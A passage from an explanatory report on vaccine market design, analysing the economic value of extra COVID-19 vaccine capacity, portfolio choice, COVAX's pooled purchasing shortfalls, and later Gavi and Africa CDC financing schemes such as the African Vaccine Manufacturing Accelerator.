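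Another 3.2 billion annual courses of capacity would cost $32 billion at the five-candidate example's price of $10 per course. That is about 1% of the $3.5 trillion it would save. A government could not know in advance which vaccine would work, so it would have to pay for many factories that turned out to be useless. The savings in this example would still exceed the cost even if most of the factories were wasted.

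### The value of the next billion courses

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, by Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, made a more detailed estimate in early 2021, which is the source of the $5,800 figure for the value of an annual course. They began with an International Monetary Fund forecast that the pandemic would cost the world $12 trillion in lost output over two years, or $500 billion a month. They doubled this to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. Other economists had much higher figures. David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the losses in the United States alone at $16 trillion, which Castillo and colleagues calculated would mean about $3.5 trillion a month worldwide.

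They assumed that the world had capacity for three billion courses a year, half of it ready in January 2021 and half in April. Over two years, they valued this at $17.4 trillion. (Athey and colleagues give $18.8 trillion, or about $6,200 per annual course, because they assume that all the capacity was ready in January.)

| Capacity (courses a year) | Total benefit | Added by the last billion | Months to vaccinate 70% of the world |
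|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion | 66 |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | $4.5 trillion | 34 |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | $2.4 trillion | 23 |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 18 |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion | 14 |

The $5,800 is the average value per course across all three billion, compared with having no vaccine. A government deciding whether to build more capacity needs to know the value of the next billion courses, which is much lower. A fourth billion would have been worth about $1,400 per annual course if companies had built that capacity on the same schedule as the rest, $989 if it had started production in April 2021, and only $576 if it had started in July.

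Castillo and colleagues compare these values with the $6 to $40 that buyers paid per course. The units differ because capacity for one course a year can make nearly two courses over the two-year period. Adjusting for this lowers $5,800 to roughly $3,200 for each course made. The values still far exceed the prices, and even $576 is 14 times the highest price.

The estimates for extra capacity do not depend much on the assumption that early doses do the most good. When Castillo and colleagues assumed instead that every vaccination was equally useful, the three billion courses were worth less, at $15.6 trillion. But a fourth billion in April was worth more, at $1.4 trillion, because later doses were no longer assumed to go to people who needed them less. Their starting point of three billion may also have been too high. In January and February 2021, factories produced at a rate of only 0.5 to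 0.7 billion courses a year. If the world had capacity for two billion, another billion in April would have been worth $1.9 trillion.

The agreement between the detailed estimate and the simple example is less reassuring because both assume harm of $1 trillion a month, a two-year pandemic and an end to all harm at 70% coverage. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that the results could not differ much with such similar inputs.

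### Which vaccines to back

To decide how many uncertain vaccines a government should support, Ahuja and colleagues estimated the chance of success for each candidate in development in August 2020. They divided the risk of failure into four layers. They put the chance that a COVID-19 vaccine was possible at 90%. The candidate's general technology, or platform, had an 80% chance of working if it was well established, 60% if it was mRNA and 40% if it was DNA. The particular version of the platform then had an 80% chance of working. The candidate itself had a 50% chance of getting through its trials and into large-scale production if it was already in final trials, but only 14% if nobody had yet tested it in people.

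A candidate succeeds only if nothing goes wrong in any layer, so an established type of vaccine in final trials has a chance of

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28.8%

The layers also account for similar vaccines tending to fail together. Suppose a government has backed one inactivated-virus vaccine and wants to add another candidate. A second inactivated vaccine has the same 28.8% chance of success as one that uses a harmless adenovirus to carry genetic material, but two inactivated vaccines would both fail if that type did not work against COVID-19. The chance of at least one success is therefore 43.2% with two inactivated vaccines and 48.4% with one of each kind.

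Ahuja and colleagues built the list one candidate at a time, always adding the one that most improved the overall result, which in the version below is the chance of at least one success. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm because it takes the best next step without checking whether a different combination would be better overall. For lists of up to seven vaccines, Athey and colleagues checked every combination and found none better than the greedy algorithm's list.

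| Order added | Type of vaccine | Stage in August 2020 | Its own chance | Added to the chance of at least one success | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inactivated virus | Phase 3 | 28.8% | 28.8 points | 28.8% |
| 2 | Adenovirus | Phase 3 | 28.8% | 19.6 points | 48.4% |
| 3 | mRNA | Phase 3 | 21.6% | 10.0 points | 58.4% |
| 4 | Inactivated virus | Phase 3 | 28.8% | 7.4 points | 65.8% |
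| 5 | Protein | Phase 2 | 18.4% | 5.0 points | 70.8% |
| 10 | Adenovirus | Phase 2 | 18.4% | 1.4 points | 82.1% |
| 15 | DNA | Phase 2 | 9.2% | 0.5 points | 85.8% |
| 20 | Protein | Phase 1 | 13.2% | 0.2 points | 87.3% |

The mRNA vaccine comes third even though a second inactivated vaccine was more likely to work on its own. Adding the mRNA vaccine brings the total to 58.4%, compared with 58.2% with the inactivated vaccine. No list can exceed 90%, because there was a 10% chance that no COVID-19 vaccine would work.

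Going from five candidates to fifteen raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. If every company builds enough capacity to vaccinate the United States in three months, Athey and colleagues estimate that the expected cost rises from $53 billion to $177 billion. The extra $124 billion is worth spending if a three-month head start is worth at least $825 billion. They put the gain at $1.6 trillion or more, so they conclude that it is. But that gain is for the whole world, and the factories in the example are only large enough for the United States. In a separate calculation, Ahuja and colleagues estimated that starting three months early was worth $390 billion to the United States. By that estimate, fifteen full-sized factories would have been too many for the country to buy for its own benefit alone.

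### Twenty-seven candidates or six

Ahuja and colleagues found that backing many vaccine candidates costs a government much less if it can buy capacity in small amounts, with more for the promising ones and less for the others, than if it must buy a full-sized factory for each. They calculated that the United States should have backed 27 candidates, with enough capacity for 462 million courses a month. Most of that capacity would have been for vaccines that failed, so the expected usable capacity was 98 million courses a month. They put the cost at $55.5 billion, or $170 per American, and the expected benefit of vaccinating people three months sooner at $301.7 billion.

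Operation Warp Speed spent $18 billion on six candidates, according to Athey and colleagues. The difference in capacity was probably larger than these totals suggest, because the $18 billion also paid for doses and trials, while the $55.5 billion would have paid only for capacity. But the $55.5 billion excludes the bonuses companies would need for sharing the risk. In the team's worldwide programme, payments to the companies raised the cost by a quarter.

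The recommended number of candidates depends heavily on a country's income. It was 21 for Germany, Britain and Australia, 12 for Chile, and an average of 1.3 for low-income countries. The main reason is that Ahuja and colleagues measured economic harm as a share of national income and also valued lives in proportion to income. A poor country therefore gained only about 30 cents per person, after costs, from investing before approval. This low return may explain why few poor countries signed early contracts, but it doesn't measure how much their people needed vaccines. Buying vaccines that had already succeeded was far more valuable. At the start of 2021, enough capacity to vaccinate 40% of the people in low-income countries within a year would have been worth $350 per annual course, even by the same method.

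In February 2021, Ahuja and colleagues compared their advice with what governments had done. They counted only the vaccines that had worked, and used a higher capacity price of $20 because many countries would have been buying at once. If the United States had followed the advice, it would have had capacity for 1.05 billion courses a year instead of 0.45 billion. It would have vaccinated 70% of its people by March 2021 instead of July, a gain of $167 billion. The world would have reached 70% by October 2021 instead of June 2022, a gain of $1.14 trillion.

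In their 2022 review, Athey and colleagues put the world's gain at $1.7 trillion. Most of the difference from the February paper's figure probably comes from a lower estimate of the capacity the world had built. The February paper used companies' announcements, which added up to 3.75 billion courses a year. In the appendix to the published version, Ahuja and colleagues cut this to 3 billion because many announcements had proved too optimistic. The recommended capacity stayed at 7.12 billion, so the shortfall grew. Ahuja and colleagues also changed their assumptions about how countries would share the doses.

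For the United States, the recommended capacity would have cost about $73 billion at $20 per annual course, including the factories for vaccines that failed. A gain of $167 billion easily justifies that, but the return is smaller than the slogan "spending billions to save trillions" implies, and an official could reasonably have hesitated.

### Changing the assumptions

Ahuja and colleagues also calculated the best US programme under different assumptions. The table converts their figures per person into national totals.

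| Assumption | Candidates | Cost | Expected benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 27 | $55.5 billion | $302 billion | $246 billion |
| Half the budget | 18 | $27.7 billion | $253 billion | $225 billion |
| Each candidate half as likely to fail for reasons of its own | 25 | $40.4 billion | $332 billion | $291 billion |
| Capacity costs $40 instead of $10 | 12 | $89.7 billion | $235 billion | $145 billion |

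Half of the $55.5 billion budget would have kept 91% of the net gain. The first $27.7 billion returns about nine dollars for each dollar spent, but the second returns less than two. The case for spending much more than Warp Speed did is therefore strong, but the case for spending the full budget is weaker and could disappear if the model is somewhat wrong. Athey and colleagues say that even half the budget would have more than doubled Warp Speed's spending, but by their own figures it would have been about one and a half times as much.

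The estimated odds of success were almost certainly too low. By January 2021, Ahuja and colleagues knew of only one well-funded vaccine that had definitely failed. The University of Queensland had developed it, and Australia had agreed to pay $1 billion for 51 million doses. Researchers abandoned it because it caused false positives on HIV tests. Warp Speed's five successes out of six also suggest that the estimate was too low. However, Ahuja and colleagues counted a vaccine as a success only if the company could also make it quickly in large quantities, and several of the authorised vaccines had manufacturing problems.

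When vaccine candidates are more likely to work, a government needs fewer spare factories, but each factory is more likely to be useful. For rich countries, the first effect is larger, so the recommended capacity falls by about a quarter. The US bill would still have been $40 billion, more than twice what Warp Speed spent. If officials knew which candidates were likely to work, they had a good reason to back only six, but that knowledge also strengthened the case for building more capacity for those six.

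The assumed cost of capacity is a bigger problem. In their main calculation, Ahuja and colleagues assumed that a country could buy unlimited capacity at $10 per annual course. But if every country had taken their advice, countries would have competed for the same tanks, bags and trained staff. In an alternative calculation, the price rises by 3% for each 1% increase in capacity. Worldwide demand then pushes the price to about $40, the world's net gain falls by half, and manufacturers with low costs make large profits. Even then, the United States should have spent more than Warp Speed did, but much of the money would have gone into higher prices.

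Ahuja and colleagues thought supply could respond fairly well, since capacity at the end of 2020 had exceeded the early forecasts. They also cite an estimate that enough mRNA capacity to vaccinate the whole world in a year would cost less than $4 billion. But the bag shortage of 2021 suggests a limit, since nobody could have built a new bag factory quickly at any price. Money spent in mid-2020 could probably have bought a lot more capacity, especially if some of it had gone to suppliers, but the same amount spent a year later would have bought much less.

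The estimates were too low because Ahuja and colleagues assumed in August 2020 that treatments, contact tracing and other measures would halve the harm by the time a vaccine arrived. Infections were instead at a record high when mass vaccination began that December.

### After 70%

The assumption that the harm ends at 70% coverage came from a standard formula for herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that an outbreak shrinks by itself. If each infected person would otherwise infect 2.2 others, and the vaccine prevents 75% of transmission, the required coverage is

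(1 − 1/2.2) / 0.75 ≈ 73%

which Athey and colleagues round to 70%. Later variants spread more easily, and the vaccines were better at preventing severe illness than at preventing transmission. Protection also faded. By 2022, epidemiologists no longer treated herd immunity as the goal.

About 470,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2021, nearly half of them after 1 July. Ahuja and colleagues had expected the United States to reach 70% vaccination that month even without extra capacity. Some of those who died had not been vaccinated, and others had lost some of their protection. More factories in 2020 would have done little about either problem.

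Speed also depended on how quickly people could be vaccinated, not just on factories. To finish by March, the United States would have had to give almost six million injections a day from the beginning of January. Castillo and colleagues define capacity to include the transport and medical staff needed to deliver the vaccine, but the $10 price covers only production, so the benefits depend on spending that the $55.5 billion does not include.

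In poorer countries, supply eventually stopped being the main problem. Ahuja and colleagues had expected existing capacity to be enough to vaccinate 70% of the world by June 2022. That month, 54% of people in lower-middle-income countries had received a full initial course, but only 13% in low-income countries. Africa's first COVID-19 vaccine factory had no orders. Castillo and colleagues had estimated that capacity for another billion courses could allow low-income countries to finish vaccination up to ten months sooner. Athey and colleagues later conceded that the extra capacity might not have made much difference.

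Demand may have been low because the vaccines came late. Surveys early in the pandemic found that people in some poorer countries were more willing to be vaccinated than people in some richer ones, and by 2022 the disease may have seemed less threatening. The low coverage therefore doesn't prove that earlier doses would have gone to waste. But a calculation in which people accept every dose until 70% of each country is covered must overstate what factories alone could have achieved.

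### Lives saved by an earlier start

*Pandemic preparedness and response*, a 2025 survey of experts, cites an estimate that vaccines saved more than 14 million lives worldwide in the first year. Another widely used estimate is up to 20 million. Both compare the actual rollout with a world that had no vaccines, so like the $5,800 average, they don't measure what a faster rollout would have added. They also depend on guesses about how long people would have kept avoiding one another without vaccines.

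Więcek, Johnston and colleagues (2023) studied the value of time directly in *Vaccines at Velocity*. They fitted an epidemic model to the deaths and vaccinations recorded in Britain and the United States, then simulated vaccination starting 30, 60 or 90 days earlier. The study is not a fully independent check, because Więcek had worked on the earlier economic papers and the team belonged to 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for faster vaccine testing. But it uses what happened in the pandemic instead of forecasts.

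| | Deaths avoided by 1 July 2021 | Deaths avoided by 1 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 30 days earlier | 53,000 | 45,000 |
| United States, 90 days earlier | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| Britain, 30 days earlier | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Britain, 90 days earlier | 48,000 | 65,000 |

In the United States, half the benefit of a 90-day head start disappears by the end of the year. People vaccinated earlier lose their protection earlier, which leaves more of them vulnerable to the next winter wave. In some runs of the model, the earlier start leads to more deaths overall. A booster campaign could have prevented some of this. The economists' models leave out fading immunity.

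The benefit also depends on when waves of infection come. Athey and colleagues treat each month as equally harmful, so they value every month saved at $1 trillion. In Britain, cases were already rising rapidly in winter 2020, so a 30-day head start would have protected few people before the peak. A 90-day head start would have made many more people immune in time.

The economists' figures allow a rough comparison with these results. Ahuja and colleagues valued an American life at $7 million but assumed that each COVID-19 death took away only 10 of 71 years of life, which values a death at just under $1 million. Avoiding 130,000 deaths would then be worth about $128 billion, and avoiding 65,000 about $64 billion. They put the total US gain from a three-month head start at $390 billion, so most of it would have to come from an earlier economic recovery, which Więcek and colleagues did not study.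 If each death were valued at the full $7 million, avoiding even 65,000 deaths would be worth more than $390 billion.

The comparison is also imperfect because Więcek and colleagues modeled earlier approval rather than larger factories. They assumed companies would have produced no more vaccine in 2020 than they did. In the United States, production limited the rollout only in the 90-day scenario. It never did in Britain, because they assumed the available doses would go to whichever country could use them first. If approval had come only slightly earlier, faster trials would therefore have saved lives in these two countries without any new factories. Larger factories would have mattered more for countries that had to wait longer for doses.

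### Getting more from the same factories

Governments could also have vaccinated people faster by giving each person less vaccine. In December 2020, Britain extended the gap between first and second doses from four weeks to twelve so that more people could get a first dose quickly. Więcek and colleagues cite an estimate that this prevented 10,000 deaths by September 2021.

Smaller doses might have prevented more deaths with the same capacity. If the active ingredient limits production, halving the amount in each dose doubles the number of doses. In a simulation that Athey and colleagues describe, half doses that were 80% as effective as full ones prevented a third more deaths. Full doses matched them only when half doses were 40% as effective. Health officials had used the same approach against yellow fever in Africa, where the WHO recommended one-fifth doses during a shortage.

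A trial of smaller doses would have cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, compared with billions for new factories. But a company with an authorised vaccine has little to gain from such a trial, because a bad result could damage confidence in its product and the public would get most of the benefit from a good one. If governments had paid for these trials in 2020 and the smaller doses had worked, factory capacity for the next billion courses would have been worth less than Castillo and colleagues estimated.

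### Why governments stopped short

Athey and colleagues offer several explanations for why governments departed from their advice, some of which would make the governments' choices fairly sensible. A government that spends somewhat less than the ideal amount loses little, as the half-budget result shows. The economists also counted each dollar of public spending as costing one dollar, although raising it through taxes does some further damage to the economy. And officials may have had better information about which vaccines would work.

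The other explanations are less flattering to officials. A politician who pays for five failed vaccines may look wasteful even if the sixth ends the pandemic, and politicians don't want to be seen giving drug companies money for factories that end up idle. Some governments may have waited for an international body to take the lead. Athey and colleagues also suspect that the people who knew most about buying vaccines in ordinary times found it hardest to adjust to an emergency. They may not have realised how little a fixed price per dose encourages companies to build larger factories.

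These explanations are speculative, and Athey and colleagues don't try to measure how much each mattered. The political ones seem plausible for the United States, which could easily have borrowed another $10 billion or $20 billion. Castillo and colleagues cite an IMF estimate that governments worldwide were then spending about $1.5 trillion a month to support their economies.

Officials may also have believed that factories and equipment were not available at any price. If so, they were partly right, and spending more during the crisis would have only partly solved the problem. Ahuja and colleagues argue that governments can change this before the next pandemic by stockpiling materials and keeping spare production lines. Athey and colleagues cite an estimate that spending $60 billion on such preparations, plus about $2 billion a year afterwards, would bring the world an average net benefit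 of $28 billion a year. But governments would have to spend most of the money when there is no pandemic and voters have other priorities.

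## COVAX and pooled buying

Most countries could not have afforded to back even one vaccine, let alone six at once, as the United States could. COVAX, which began in April 2020, tried to solve this by having rich and poor countries buy vaccines together. Four organisations ran it: Gavi, WHO, UNICEF and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research. COVAX had shipped almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, a total it had planned to reach by the end of 2021.

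### Who paid and who got the doses

According to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), 193 countries took part. Donors subsidised the doses for 92 poorer countries, and the other members, called self-financing participants, paid for their own. COVAX spread its orders over about ten vaccines, so a country whose chosen vaccine failed would still have a claim on the ones that worked. This was a form of insurance for rich countries, while COVAX might be the only seller available to a poor country.

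COVAX planned to share out the early doses in proportion to population until every member had enough for 20% of its people. Its goal for 2021 included 950 million doses for the 92 supported countries, 950 million for the self-financing ones and 50 million for refugees and displaced people.

A self-financing country could either commit to buying its doses through COVAX or sign an optional purchase agreement, which let it decide later which vaccines to take. Ahuja and colleagues report that most chose the optional agreement. It also allowed a country to keep COVAX in reserve while buying directly from manufacturers. But the more members did this, the fewer firm commitments COVAX could show a company deciding how large a factory to build.

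Gavi called the donor-funded part of COVAX the COVAX AMC, but Ahuja and colleagues describe it as an AMC in name only. Unlike in the pneumococcal scheme, Gavi negotiated advance purchase agreements with individual manufacturers and offered no open top-up or tail price. Three of these colleagues, Athey, Kremer and Snyder, had advised on COVAX's design.

Named contracts were probably the right choice. Under an open AMC, a supplier has no duty to serve the fund first, and a country can get its doses by offering slightly more for each one. Ahuja and colleagues call this poaching. The risk was lower for the pneumococcal vaccine, because demand grew slowly and the eligible countries had little money to make their own deals. A contract with a named company can reserve doses, but only if the buyer has the money to sign it.

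### The back of the queue

The United States and the EU signed large contracts in the summer of 2020. The first big COVAX fundraising events that RTI International lists were in 2021 and raised $6.3 billion and then $2.4 billion. Until donors paid, Gavi was afraid of promising more than it could afford, so it took more than half of its supply as options to buy instead of firm orders. An option costs the buyer less, but it gives the manufacturer little reason to expand production, since the buyer can decide not to buy.

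In the earlier example, a factory makes 10 million courses a month and has orders for 60 million from each of two rich countries. A pool that also wants 60 million, but spends six months raising the money, signs third. It gets its first course after a year, when the factory has finished the other two orders. If the pool had had the cash at the start, it could have paid for a second production line, which would have added to the world's supply and filled the pool's whole order in the first six months.

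Manufacturers did not disclose their order books, so COVAX did not know how long the queue for doses was and often could not tell countries how many to expect or when. RTI International found that many countries had lost trust in COVAX by 2022 as a result.

COVAX also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. In March 2021, as infections surged at home, India halted most vaccine exports. Serum did not resume shipments to COVAX until late November.

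| | Goal for end of 2021 | Delivered by end of 2021 | Delivered by end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 supported countries | 950 million | 833 million | Almost 1.8 billion |
| Self-financing countries | 950 million | About 125 million | More than 200 million |
| All recipients | 2 billion | About 960 million | Almost 2 billion |

The supported countries received 88% of the doses planned for them in 2021, so most of the billion-dose shortfall fell on the self-financing countries, many of which had bought vaccines elsewhere. More than half of the doses COVAX shipped that year were donations from countries that had bought too many, so its own contracts supplied fewer than 480 million, less than a quarter of the goal. The doses also came late. Every high-income country had given an average of one dose per person by July 2021, when COVAX's deliveries were only beginning to pick up.

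### Other countries' leftovers

COVAX turned to donations, which were not part of its original design, in 2021, when it became clear that its purchase agreements would not deliver in time. Donated doses took extra work, because each shipment needed terms that suited both the donor and the manufacturer. The mRNA vaccines also needed ultra-cold storage and special syringes.

Many donated doses arrived close to their expiry dates. A UNICEF official said poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, mainly for this reason. Countries that accepted such doses had to use them quickly, which made it harder to reach remote areas or the people most at risk.

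By 2022 COVAX had more vaccine than countries wanted, but it kept accepting donated doses that richer countries no longer needed, partly to stay on good terms with donors. To make room for these doses and limit waste, it persuaded manufacturers to reduce its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. This was sensible in the short run, especially where a company had not yet made the doses, but several people told RTI International's evaluators that manufacturers might be warier of a similar buyer in the next pandemic.

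RTI International's evaluation of COVAX is fairly generous overall. The four organisations that ran the scheme commissioned the evaluation, and their staff were among the main people interviewed.

### Why rich countries bought alone

COVAX might have avoided the queue if rich countries had done all their buying through it. Ahuja and colleagues calculated whether that would have been in those countries' interest. In their model of a worldwide pool, countries contribute in proportion to national income, and the pool buys the portfolio with the greatest total net benefit. The table gives the net benefit to each group in billions of dollars.

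| Arrangement | High-income countries | Brazil, Russia, India and China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, doses shared by population | 341 | 72 | 77 |
| Pool, doses shared by contribution | 648 | 43 | 35 |
| Pool, doses shared by contribution, capacity 20% cheaper | 682 | 56 | 43 |
| Each group buys alone, from five candidates only | 573 | 46 | 38 |
| Each group buys alone, from any candidate | 651 | 49 | 41 |

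If the pool shares doses by population, high-income countries are $310 billion worse off than if they buy alone. They would do better alone even if export bans limited them to five vaccine candidates. A bulk discount that cut the price of capacity by a fifth would be worth only $34 billion to them, because early vaccination is worth so much more than it costs.

Sharing doses by contribution removes the rich countries' reason to leave, but it also defeats most of the pool's purpose. If the price of capacity were the same, the poorer groups would get slightly less from the pool than from buying alone. A pool that rich countries join out of self-interest therefore does little for poor ones, and help for poor countries has to come from donors willing to take a loss.

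The figures are a better guide to what governments will do than to what would be best for the world. Because the model values lives in proportion to national income, moving a dose from a rich country to a poor one nearly always counts as a loss. The model also leaves out what a rich country gains when fewer people are infected abroad. Including that gain would strengthen the case for joining, but it would have to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to close the gap.

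Buying alone looks worse in studies that count deaths in all countries equally. RTI International cites an estimate by Wells and Galvani that 156,900 more people would have survived if every country had received enough vaccine for 20% of its population before any country got more. At 40%, the estimate is 599,300. Moore and colleagues estimated that full sharing would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

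### Export bans as hold-up

An export ban exposes the buyer to hold-up, which usually threatens the supplier. The buyer pays for doses or capacity in another country, and once the factory is running, that country's government can keep the output. A stricter contract with the manufacturer would not help, because the manufacturer may be willing to deliver.

The threat of an export ban can do damage even if no government imposes one. Ahuja and colleagues wrote in February 2021 that governments had spent too much on vaccines made at home because they feared losing access to foreign ones. Favouring domestic vaccines gives up some of the protection of a varied portfolio. In the model, high-income countries lose $78 billion if they can buy from only five candidates. Ahuja and colleagues also noted that countries had honoured most export contracts so far, but India halted exports the following month.

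More money in 2020 would have moved COVAX up the queue, but it would not have got doses out of India in April 2021. COVAX would also have needed large orders with factories in several countries. Ahuja and colleagues recommend stronger international norms against export bans, but norms are weak protection when a government's own citizens are dying. The stockpiles of materials they propose seem more promising, because a government that expects enough vaccine for everyone has less reason to hold on to it.

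### Too few doses or too few takers?

COVAX's defenders point out that the poorest countries would have had very little vaccine without it. By the end of 2023 it had supplied 74% of all doses delivered to low-income countries, or about 0.45 doses per person, compared with 0.15 from all other sources. Imperial College London, in modelling that Gavi commissioned, estimated that these vaccines prevented 2.7 million deaths in the supported countries by the end of 2022. That figure probably overstates COVAX's effect, since nearly half of its doses were donations, some of which rich countries might have given directly. But COVAX also arranged contracts, insurance against injury claims and shipping, which many small countries would have struggled to do themselves.

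Even so, only 36% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose by the end of 2023. 3ie, a research organisation that supported an earlier evaluation, describes COVAX's supply as broadly equitable but vaccination coverage as inequitable. The dispute is over whether more vaccine would have raised coverage.

Supply was clearly the limit for most of 2021, when people in every income group wanted vaccines and poor countries could not get them. It is harder to tell whether supply remained the limit after that. From February 2022 COVAX allocated doses according to countries' requests, and it eventually met those requests in full. Yet only 39% of older adults in low-income countries ever completed a first course, although they were among the people with most to gain. Comparing doses delivered with doses used does not answer the question, because a health ministry that expects few takers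 will order fewer doses.

Many clinics also lacked the money to give the vaccines they had. Funding for staff, transport and refrigeration had not arrived when the first doses did, and countries had used only a small part of it by the end of 2021. An official in Cameroon told the evaluators that some payments took more than four months.

In January 2022 COVAX's partners began giving extra help to 34 countries where fewer than 10% of people had been vaccinated. By May 2023 average coverage in these countries had risen from 3% to 28%, and in Tanzania from 2% to 54%. Vaccine supply and other conditions also changed during this time, so the extra help cannot explain the whole increase. Still, the increase would have been unlikely if people in these countries simply had not wanted to be vaccinated. Earlier doses would probably have saved many lives, but only if money for delivering them had also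 come earlier.

### Cash for the next outbreak

Gavi has since set up a First Response Fund so it can buy vaccines in an emergency without having to raise money first. An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, is testing the fund. By late November 2026 the outbreak had killed more than 5,700 people, most of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

On 24 November Gavi signed an advance purchase commitment with the Serum Institute for up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine still in development. According to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026), which reprints Gavi's announcement, Gavi will buy the doses only if the trials succeed, regulators approve the vaccine and health authorities recommend it. Gavi has set aside up to $40 million for deals of this kind and another $10 million for protecting health workers and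 routine vaccination, of which it had committed or paid out $6 million. Separately from these amounts, it spent $7 million on 70,000 doses of an existing Ebola vaccine, which health workers are now using.

The fund addresses the problem of late money, but Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* had described a joint push and pull plan with CEPI on 5 June, more than five months before the contract was signed. The wait may not have delayed the vaccine, since Serum had already made the active ingredient for more than half a million doses. The signed contract therefore cannot have prompted that production, although the prospect of one may have. An Ebola outbreak is also an easier test than a pandemic, because rich countries are not competing for the same doses. The vaccine again comes from a single company in India.

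### A subsidy for African factories

Gavi is responding to export bans by helping to build a vaccine industry in Africa. The continent needs more than a billion doses a year but makes only about 1% of them, according to Africa CDC figures cited in *South Africa's Biovac aims to dramatically increase vaccine production* (Imray, 2026). The African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, launched in June 2024, offers manufacturers up to $1.2 billion over ten years.

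The Accelerator is closer to a true AMC than the COVAX AMC was. Gavi will pay a manufacturer $10 million to $25 million when WHO certifies the quality of a priority vaccine. It will then add up to 50 cents to the price of each dose the company delivers under a UNICEF tender. Any company that makes an eligible vaccine in Africa can qualify. Gavi hopes at least four African manufacturers will win tenders and the scheme will support 800 million doses by 2035.

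Two years after the launch, Gavi had not paid out any of this money. Gavi's *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)*, a paper for its board, reported that regulatory delays had pushed the first payments into 2026. In July 2026, Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* reported that Gavi expected to make them in the second half of the year. The board paper projected that three African manufacturers would obtain WHO certification within five years, but Gavi wants four to win tenders.

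Slow payments do not mean that a pull funding scheme has failed, but companies have to survive until the money arrives. Biovac, a South African company, hopes to begin end-to-end production of its own cholera vaccine by late 2028, and plans to make 30 to 40 million doses a year. If it won orders for 40 million doses at the highest rates, it could earn a $25 million certification payment and $20 million a year in top-ups. After about three years, the total would roughly match the €75 million ($82 million) loan it has from the EU's investment bank for a new factory. Biovac needs the loan now because the Accelerator will pay nothing before certification. MedAccess, which offers financial guarantees for health products, is working with Gavi on ways to provide money earlier.

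The top-ups are also worth little if nobody orders the vaccines, so a definite order may be more useful to a new company. Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, told NBC Namibia that the Accelerator's money was "in the bank". But Gavi had raised only $9 billion for its main vaccine programme, was still looking for another $3 billion and, according to the board paper, would buy fewer doses in the near term. Gavi (2026) said in May that it would ask its board for another $189 million, partly to buy up to 70 million doses from start-up manufacturers.

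African factories would not remove the danger of export bans altogether. A plant in Cape Town gives South Africa a more secure supply, but Zambia would still depend on South Africa's government to allow exports.

### From a price list to a paid order

African governments are also trying to pool their own purchases, through a scheme run by Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. In May 2026 the agency announced the results of its first joint tender, which covered ten medicines for mothers and babies in ten countries. It reported prices 30% to 90% below what those countries had been paying. Health Policy Watch's *What Turns Africa's Pooled Procurement Pledges Into Paid Orders?* (2 December 2026) notes that Africa CDC did not give prices for individual products or delivery costs, so governments cannot yet tell how much they would save.

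The tender produced framework agreements, which set the terms for future purchases but do not oblige anyone to buy. Each country must still place its own order and provide a deposit or an acceptable guarantee first. An agency may have a budget for a year's supply but receive the money every three months, and it may need separate approval to commit next year's budget. If it also has to find foreign currency, the order can be delayed further. Manufacturers then receive small orders at different times instead of the large, predictable one that would justify a bigger factory.

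A bank or donor could cover the gap between the order and the country's payment. Africa CDC has proposed a fund for this purpose, and the African Export-Import Bank has offered loans and payment guarantees, conditional on purchase commitments lasting several years. UNICEF already has similar help for a malaria vaccine. According to allAfrica's *Gavi and Unicef Secure Lower Malaria Vaccine Price* (2026), an advance payment from a vaccine finance agency made possible an October deal that will cut the price by about 40%, to €5.50 a dose.

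As of July 2026, Gavi paid the Accelerator's top-ups only on doses sold through its tenders with UNICEF, so vaccine makers could not collect them on sales through the African scheme. Gavi left open the possibility of including African pooled purchases later.

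## Checking a result before paying for it

An African vaccine maker gets nothing from Gavi's Accelerator until WHO certifies its product, however much it has spent. A funder that pays only for results relies almost entirely on the final check. If the check is too loose, the funder pays for something useless, and fewer suppliers will start if they fear it will reject good work.

If judges sometimes reject good vaccines, a company needs a higher price to break even. In the earlier example, a company with a 20% chance of success and a factory costing $4 a dose needed $20 a dose. If the judges turn down one good vaccine in five, the company's chance of getting paid falls to 16%, and it needs $25 a dose.

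### How donors checked a vaccine

Before any firm signed up for the pneumococcal scheme, WHO published a target product profile, a specification that companies could use to check whether their vaccines would qualify. A vaccine had to cover the strains that caused at least 60% of severe cases in the target region, and it had to include three strains common in poor countries. The seven-strain vaccine already on sale lacked two of those three, so it did not qualify for the money.

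Regulators judged whether each vaccine was safe and effective, and WHO then reviewed the data and the factory. An independent committee decided whether the vaccine matched the specification, so the donors could not refuse to pay just because they had changed their minds. The countries made the final decision, because they had to contribute a small copayment.

Most of these arrangements were older than the AMC. Companies had decades of experience with what regulators would accept, and the regulators did not work for the donors. Pfizer's COVID-19 contract also tied payment to a decision the FDA would have had to make anyway.

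Even vaccine regulators often rely on a substitute for the outcome they care about. A trial that counts cases of pneumococcal disease needs tens of thousands of infants, so GSK and Pfizer won approval for their newer vaccines mainly by measuring antibodies in infants' blood. Few other fields have as good a substitute as these antibodies, which earlier trials had linked to protection and which a company would struggle to raise without also protecting the child.

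### Paying for carbon nobody can see

Carbon removal has no equivalent of the FDA, and buyers cannot see the product. Frontier's suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. Buyers receive a record that this has happened, but a careless supplier can produce the same record as an honest one.

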